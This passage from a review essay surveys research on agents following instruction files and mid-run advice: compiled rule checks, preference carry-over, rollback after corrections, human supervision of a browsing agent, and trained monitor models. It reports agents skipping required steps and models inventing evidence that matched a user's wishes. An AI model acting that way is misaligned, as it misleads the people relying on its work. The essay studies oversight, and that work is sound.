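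Shin's other results suggest that visibility also matters. When the model had to report on each file before opening the next, average compliance was 63% instead of 0%. A supervisor who wants an agent to take every step could therefore ask for a short output from each one, although the log would still be a better check than those outputs.

The studies also measured different things. Gloaguen and colleagues counted how often agents used a recommended tool. An agent told to use only uv would raise their average by using it twice, even if it also used a forbidden alternative five times. Shin measured the share of required steps that the model carried out, so every omission lowered the score. A researcher could test how much the effort of obeying matters by keeping the model and the instruction the same and varying the number of files from two to fifty.

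### Compiling rules into checks

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, counts violations, which Gloaguen and colleagues' measure could miss. ContextCov is a system that turns an instruction file into programs that check an agent's work:

1. It splits the file into separate rules and keeps their headings, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests.
2. A language model rewrites each rule as a complete statement and decides what kind of check it needs.
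3. Claude Code writes the check. For rules that require judgement, it writes guidelines for a language model to apply instead.
4. While the agent works, the checks block forbidden commands and report violations in its code, so that it can correct them.

For example, the instruction file for Microsoft's code editor VS Code forbids the command "npm run compile". If an agent tries to run it, ContextCov blocks it, returns the rule and suggests an alternative. A rule against using another component's stored settings is harder to express as code, so for that rule a language model only gives a warning.

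Sharma tested this on the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks, using the OpenCode harness with GPT-5.2. The agent had the instruction file in its context in every condition. In one condition, a second language model also criticised the agent's changes, and in another, ContextCov checked them. The agent could receive up to five rounds of either kind of feedback.

| Condition | Final changes with no detected violation | Tasks solved |
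|---|---|---|
| File only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| File and criticism from a second model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| File and compiled checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

When the agent had only the instruction file, a third of its changes broke at least one rule. This is compatible with Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that agents usually follow instructions, because an agent can follow nearly all of a long file and still often break something in it. ContextCov produced an average of 66 checks per project, and the agent's changes contained only 0.62 violations on average.

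The rise to 88.3% is harder to interpret, because Sharma scored compliance with the same checks that had guided the agent. An agent that can see its violations and try again should do better on that measure, even where a check does not match the rule. Such mismatches were fairly common. People who reviewed a sample of 384 violations that the checks had found in existing code judged about 83% to be real. The rules may also be easier to check than those that developers write themselves, because a language model generated the instruction files from the projects' documentation and settings.

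The poor result for criticism may be a reporting error. Sharma reports identical scores from the compiled checks and the critic model for the same changes, with 151 of 300 clean and an average of 1.01 violations. Two such different methods are very unlikely to produce exactly the same figures, so Sharma may have entered the critic's figures in both places. If so, we can't compare the 50.3% with the other two rates, and the study gives no good reason to think that criticism makes agents less compliant.

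The checks also seem to have helped the agent solve tasks. It solved 22 tasks with the checks that it failed with the file alone, and failed 9 that it solved with the file alone (p = 0.031, not corrected for making three comparisons). But this doesn't establish that following the rules produced better code. The agent with checks had up to five chances to revise its work and took 29% longer on an average attempt, while the agent with only the file had no chances to revise. Among the changes made with only the file, those that broke no rule solved the task 55% of the time and those that broke a rule 49% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance.

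Compiled checks can also turn a soft preference into a hard constraint. ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so it responds to "Use pnpm" by blocking three other package managers throughout the project, even if the developer only meant to state a preference. Sharma argues that blocking too much is better than blocking too little, since a developer can then make the rule more precise. However, an agent working overnight may have to wait until morning for someone to fix the rule.

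### Carrying a preference to a new task

Users reveal some preferences only when they correct an assistant. *ProcessPrefBench* (Yang and Liu, 2026) tested whether a correction in one conversation could improve the answer to a later request that doesn't repeat it. In one case, a user told an assistant to analyse a product by looking at who uses it and how, instead of breaking down its market share. Six weeks later, the same user asked about a different product.

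The benchmark has 66 such pairs. For each one, the user confirmed that the earlier preference should apply to the later task. Three models then answered the later request under several conditions, including no history, the whole earlier conversation, and a short instruction the model had extracted from that conversation. Another language model scored how well each answer reflected the preference. A score of 0 meant the preference was absent, 1 that it had a local or cosmetic effect, and 2 that it changed how the answer worked.

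| Model | No history | Whole conversation | Extracted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.79 | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

On average, the whole conversation raised the score by 0.204 and the extracted instruction by 0.244. Both gains are real but modest on this benchmark, and the difference between them isn't statistically significant. Only DeepSeek's average passed 1, so the other two models' answers often reflected the preference superficially or not at all.

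Yang and Liu also tried telling the models to apply the extracted preference only if it was relevant. Every model scored lower than when told to apply it outright, and Qwen-Max did no better than with no history. The preference was relevant in all 66 cases, so the models set it aside too often, and the benchmark can't show whether the conditional wording would keep them from applying an irrelevant one. The benchmark also gives the model the right conversation, which an assistant in ordinary use would first have to find among months of others.

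The cases come from only two users, who contributed 52 and 14, and one of them is an author of the paper. Both use the same reading and annotation product for research and analysis. The results show that a preference can carry over for these two people, but not how well one would carry over for other people or for a coding agent.

Models given the user's preference were also more likely to present specific evidence that the task materials didn't support. This happened in 5.8% of answers without any history, 10.1% with the whole conversation, and 10.4% with the extracted instruction. In the examples that Yang and Liu examined, the user's preference called for a particular kind of evidence, and the model supplied it without any basis. A person who asks for well-sourced analysis could therefore get an answer that looks more like what she wanted but is less reliable. ProcessPrefBench scores only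 the written answers, so it lacks a log of which sources the assistant had opened, which would help to separate real research from imitation.

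## Experiments with advice sent while an agent is working

A mid-run message reaches the agent after it has made some choices and perhaps acted on them, whereas a standing instruction is in its context before work begins. The message's effect therefore depends on whether the supervisor noticed the problem in time, when the harness delivers the message, and what the agent has already done.

### How a message reaches a working agent

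*KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes an open-source coding assistant that lets the user send a message at any moment during a task. The harness lets the current tool call finish, then adds the message to the conversation just before the model's next step. The model receives it as an ordinary user message, along with the record of everything the agent has done so far, so the agent doesn't have to start again.

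Suppose a developer sees an agent start a forty-minute test run and types "just run the payments tests". The harness holds her message until the command finishes. The agent can follow her advice next time, but to avoid the wait she has to cancel the command herself. If the agent is sending an email instead, her message arrives after the email has gone.

An agent may also receive a message and not follow it. In a long task, the agent may even lose the message, because KISS Sorcar, like most of the harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied, replaces a long conversation with a summary.

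### What it costs to change course late

If the agent has only read files, it can usually follow new advice at little cost. If it has booked a flight, it may have to pay to change course. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes by how far the agent can undo them:

| Class | What undoing it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing, because the action changed nothing outside the agent | Searching for flights |
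| Reversible | An exact inverse | Drafting an itinerary, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable | A further action that makes the result acceptable | Booking a flight, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | Nothing would work, or the cost is prohibitive | Making a payment that has settled |

(Programmers usually call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Zhai and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for actions that leave the world unchanged.)

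They propose a rule called earliest-conflict rollback. When a message arrives, the harness does the following:

1. It goes through the agent's compensable and irreversible actions in order, and a language model judges whether each one fits the revised request.
2. It stops at the first action that doesn't fit and rolls back to the point just before it.
3. It undoes or compensates for everything the agent did after that point, as far as it can.
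4. It removes the later steps from the model's context, and the model makes a new plan.

If every action fits, the agent simply continues with the revised request.

To see how this works, suppose an agent is arranging a business trip and has taken six steps when the supervisor writes "go by train instead of flying":

| Step | Action | Class | Response under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for flights and hotels | Idempotent | Keeps the results |
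| 2 | Checks the visa rules | Idempotent | Keeps the results |
| 3 | Drafts an itinerary | Reversible | Keeps the draft |
| 4 | Emails the itinerary to the client | Compensable | Sends a correction |
| 5 | Books a hotel | Compensable | Cancels the hotel |
| 6 | Books a flight | Compensable | Cancels the flight for a fee |

The email is the earliest conflict because it tells the client to expect a flight, so the harness rolls back to the end of step 3. The draft itinerary also mentions the flight, but the rule doesn't check reversible actions, so the model has to correct the draft when it plans again. The agent cancels the hotel booking because it came after the email, even though the traveller still needs the hotel.

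Zhai and colleagues prove that this rollback point is the cheapest under three assumptions:

- Whether the work up to a given point fits the revised request depends only on the compensable and irreversible actions in it.
- Rolling back further never makes compensation cheaper.
- Rolling back further never wastes less work.

The proof is that any later rollback point leaves a conflicting action in place, and any earlier one costs at least as much. But the theorem only compares rollback points, so it doesn't cover cancelling the flight and keeping the hotel, which would be cheaper here. And if the flight was non-refundable and the payment has settled, no rollback will recover the money.

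The rollback rule also treats the supervisor's message as a hard constraint. Suppose cancelling the flight costs 60, and she would pay only 20 to have the traveller go by train. The rule cancels the flight whatever the fee, while an agent that treated her preference as a penalty, as in PDDL, would keep it. When the advice is about method, it can be unclear whether a past action conflicts with the message. If she writes "phone hotels instead of emailing them" after the agent has secured a room by email, she probably doesn't want it to give up the room.

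An agent can also use dependencies, rather than the order of events, to decide what to redo after a correction. In *CohortFlow*, Chen, Serapio and colleagues (2026) built an agent that selects patients who meet the criteria for a clinical study. If a clinician changes a laboratory threshold during the work, the agent rewrites that criterion and recomputes only the results that depend on it. When several corrections arrive, it applies them in order, each to the version produced by the previous one.

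They tested the first part, rewriting the criteria, on 126 corrections, of which 111 arrived mid-run. Rewriting cut the average time to handle a mid-run correction by 44.3% compared with regenerating all the criteria. Accuracy was about the same, at 77.0% against 76.4% (p = 0.493). In the 35 cases where they could compare how the two systems combined criteria with "and" and "or", the agent was right in 30 and the restart in 33, a difference too small to mean much. They tested reusing database results on only three corrections. The agent mostly reads a database, so it has little to undo, and the corrections changed which patients to find, not how to find them.

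### Rolling back in simulation

Zhai and colleagues tested their rule on StreamBench, a set of three tasks: planning an event, arranging travel, and writing and publishing a report. Each takes 12 to 15 steps with simulated tools. The user's message arrived immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted that action. For example, the user might ask for an outdoor barbecue just after the agent had sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner.

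The main experiment had 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, including 144 for each method below. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5 against the revised request. "Wasted steps" are steps the agent took before the message and then discarded.

| Response to the message | Quality | Wasted steps | Total steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 136,800 |
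| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 30.2 | 116,600 |
| Add the message and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 28.2 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the message | 1.99 | 0 | 22.9 | 110,000 |
| Know the revised request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 18.0 | 77,100 |

Rolling back produced results about as good as restarting, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps. This ratio depends heavily on when the message was sent. The message always came right after the first action that the agent couldn't exactly undo, so rolling back could waste only about one step, while restarting discarded all the research before that action. In separate simulations with a scripted stand-in for the model, Zhai and colleagues sent the message after all the compensable and irreversible actions. Rolling back then wasted 2.10 steps and restarting wasted 7.67, less than four times as many.

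The overall savings were also much smaller than a reader might expect from the figure of 14.6. Rolling back took only 9% fewer steps in total than restarting, and used 17% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes, and the usual basis for its price). A user who pays by the token might therefore prefer to restart if the agent's actions are easy to undo, but not if each cancelled booking means apologising to a client.

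Rolling back scored 0.29 higher on average than simply adding the message, as KISS Sorcar does. This comparison matters more for existing harnesses. Most of the advantage came from messages that narrowed the request, such as a new spending limit, where rolling back scored 2.72 and adding the message scored 1.92. When the message only added something, such as another group to invite, the two methods scored nearly the same.

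Zhai and colleagues also break down the scores by four sets of tools, which differ in how many tools have effects that the agent can't exactly undo. Rolling back did better than adding the message with only one set, which casts some doubt on its advantage. But these figures can't all be right, because adding the message scored 2.78 with one set and at least 2.92 with each of the others, so its overall average must be higher than the reported 2.78.

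The results were worse with Claude Haiku 4.5, in 60 runs per method. Rolling back scored 2.07, about the same as ignoring the message (2.08) and lower than restarting (2.48). With GPT-4o mini, rolling back scored only 0.03 higher than adding the message. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the method needs a model that can make a coherent new plan after a rollback, which seems right. Newer models may well do better, but StreamBench doesn't test them.

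Most of the messages also changed the task itself, for example from an indoor dinner to a barbecue, so these results are only indirect evidence about strategy preferences. The messages closest to strategy advice changed the order in which the agent should do things. The agent scored only 1.07 when it ignored these messages, 2.93 when the message was added, and 3.11 with rolling back, so most of the benefit came from receiving the advice.

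### Whether people notice in time

StreamBench sends its messages automatically, but a human supervisor has to notice that the agent needs advice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

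Only the first study involved live runs. Participants gave the agent three tasks at once: putting a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, listing a recipe site's tuna appetisers, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could see the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries, screenshots and the live browser. They could also edit the plan, send messages or take over the browser.

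Despite these controls, the person and agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipes in five of ten, and the aquarium passes in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants realised this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be looking at the time.

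Participants didn't always give advice when they noticed a problem. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website. The participant could have stated a simple strategy preference, "Use the official site," but decided to trust the agent. So the low rate of interruptions in usage data doesn't show that users approve of the methods they see.

Participants found the record of the agent's actions long and repetitive, and most wanted to do other work while it ran. One said it was hard to go back after missing a point. A supervisor may therefore discover a bad choice only after the agent has built several later steps on it, when changing course takes more work. Four participants wanted to return to a particular step, change it and continue from there, which is roughly what rollback offers.

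The other two studies asked people to judge finished runs. In the second, participants saw the agent's work summarised as a flowchart of its steps, as text with links to evidence, or as a checklist of requirements and assumptions. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The formats came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the process looked reasonable. This is a particular risk for someone who supervises strategy, because an agent can choose a sensible method and carry it out badly.

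In the third study, 12 new participants compared the original display with a new one that linked a checklist to the detailed record. They judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the original, a difference that could easily be chance. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the original. The sample is small and the confidence scale is crude, but better summaries might make a supervisor less likely to intervene when she should. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand, so automatically generated ones might contain more errors.

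### Preferences that form during the work

Some participants in the first study couldn't have given their advice in advance. Three discovered that the aquarium's prices varied from day to day. One then wanted the calculation to use the average price, another the highest, and the third only weekend prices. Others added dishes after seeing a menu, or changed the format of a list after reading it. When a restaurant's website failed, one participant asked the agent to compare several vendors instead.

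*ACCORD* (2026) tests how agents deal with preferences like these. It has 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks, with a language model playing the user. The simulated user may have four kinds of preference:

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated and firm | The user has the preference but doesn't mention it until asked | A shoe size |
| Unstated and flexible | The user loses some satisfaction if the agent doesn't meet it | Non-GMO protein powder |
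| Unachievable | Nothing available meets it, and the user will accept a particular alternative | Strawberry flavour, or vanilla if there is none |
| Triggered | The user forms it only after the agent mentions something relevant | Carbon-fibre plates in running shoes |

The best of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of a user's preferences in less than 30% of tasks. This standard is strict because one missed preference counts as failure. The models handled unstated preferences to some extent, but did worst on unachievable and triggered ones. Prompting them to consider at each step whether they were uncertain about the user's wishes made no meaningful difference. This isn't surprising for triggered preferences, because the user hasn't formed them yet and can't state them when asked "do you have any other requirements?", so the agent has to show her the options.

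These preferences are about the product or booking, but preferences about method can form in the same way. A relief coordinator might not think to ask for helicopters until the agent reports that the truck route crosses a damaged bridge. The simulated user in *ACCORD* is also unusually attentive. It is supposed to respond with its preference when the agent mentions the relevant fact, while the people who supervised Magentic-UI often overlooked such facts. An agent that did well on *ACCORD* could still mention the damaged bridge only near the end of a long report that the coordinator never finishes.

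### Training a second model to give advice

Two papers from October 2026 explore whether a second model could watch an agent when people can't follow every step. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) train an adviser to decide when to send a note and what to write. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) train a monitor to decide only whether and when to send one, and leave the wording to other components.

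Shen and colleagues' adviser watches an agent that answers questions by searching for information. In one example, the agent identifies the actress it needs in its first search, but then makes three more searches about the same film instead of moving on. At each new step, the adviser makes a quick yes-or-no estimate of whether a note would matter. If the estimate is high enough, the adviser reasons at more length and writes the note. The agent itself receives no training.

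The training signal comes from replaying the agent's work. The researchers take a point in an earlier run, have the adviser write several different notes there, and let the agent continue several times with each note and several times without any. The quick estimate learns to rank points by

priority = average of |success with a note − success without a note|

where the average covers the different notes. Suppose the agent succeeds 40% of the time without a note, and 70%, 50% and 20% of the time with three different notes. The changes are 30, 10 and 20 percentage points, so the priority is 20. Because the formula ignores whether a change is good or bad, the adviser learns where notes make a difference, which includes places where they do damage.

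The adviser learns what to write by comparing each result with the average of all of them, including the result without a note. In this example the average is 45%, so training encourages the first two notes and discourages the third. But training can also encourage a harmful note if the other notes are much worse. Suppose the agent succeeds 50% of the time without a note, and 40%, 10% and 0% of the time with the three notes. The average is now 25%, so training encourages the first note, even though sending nothing would have been better.

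On seven question-answering benchmarks, an untrained adviser improved the agent's score by 1.84 points. After training, the adviser improved it by 6.66 points, sending an average of 0.93 notes per task. In a more complex system with agents in five roles, an untrained adviser made performance worse, while the trained one improved it by 5.34 points. A capable model can therefore be a poor supervisor if it hasn't been trained to give advice.

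Li and colleagues measured that harm more directly. They took 1,864 runs of two agents on three benchmarks: coding tasks with simulated apps, household tasks described in text, and online shopping. At every step except the last, they inserted a message and let the agent finish. They repeated this with four sources of advice, namely the agent's own reflection, a critic, a stronger model, and an adviser with notes on common mistakes. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings, each of which they scored as

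effect of the message = final score with the message − score of the original run

This is close to a controlled comparison, which logs of real interruptions lack. On the coding tasks, all four kinds of message lowered the average score of runs that had originally succeeded. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average loss from a message sent at a random step was as high as 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other.

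Some of this loss may not be caused by the message. If an agent's choices vary from one attempt to the next, a successful run could fail when repeated, even without a message. Shen and colleagues' design accounts for this by also repeating the continuation without a note, whereas Li and colleagues compare each result with the original run.

They also examined whether an agent's uncertainty indicates when it needs help. Together, 14 measures of the model's confidence in its own output were moderately good at identifying coding runs that would fail, but none reliably picked out the step where a message would help most. In a failed run, the typical correlation between a measure and the benefit of advice at each step was at most 0.15. This is a reason for caution about systems such as Das and colleagues' planner, which asks its expert for preferences when it is uncertain, although that planner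 measures uncertainty differently. The best step also depended heavily on the source of the advice, so there may be no single right moment to interrupt.

Li and colleagues' monitor therefore combines all 14 measures to predict what effect a message would have at each step. They trained it on the results of the earlier experiments. It sends at most one message per run, and only if the predicted benefit passes a threshold. They set the threshold using a "harm budget", which limits the share of otherwise successful runs that the monitor may disturb.

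The monitor improved the average score in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and mode, by 7.8 points overall. In six of them, it rolled back a finished run, so some of the gain may come from giving the agent a second try. In the other six, it sent the message during the run, and the gain averaged 6.9 points and ranged from 1.1 to 18.6.

The two papers' results seem to differ on how often to interrupt. Li and colleagues got better results with a tight harm budget than by sending more messages. When Shen and colleagues had their adviser intervene as often as possible, its benefit rose from 6.66 to 17.11 points. One possible reason is that Shen and colleagues' adviser was trained to write notes, while Li and colleagues' messages came from models without such training. An unnecessary note may also do less damage in a search task, where the agent can ignore a useless result, than in a coding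 task, where the note may lead the agent to change something that already works.

In both systems, a person still has to set the goal, choose how to score success, and decide what the adviser can see and which kinds of message it may send. They also have to decide how readily it should interrupt, using Shen and colleagues' threshold or Li and colleagues' harm budget. A supervisor who minds a failed run much more than a slow one might choose differently from the researchers.

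But neither result by itself shows that the notes convey a person's preferences. As with Jain and Grossmann's agents, the training rewards only success at the task, so it wouldn't teach the adviser to mention a supervisor's preference for official websites if unofficial ones worked just as well. The supervisor could add the preference to the goal or include it in the score, and the adviser might then remind the agent of it at useful moments. Testing this would require measuring both whether the agent followed her preference and whether it got the answer.
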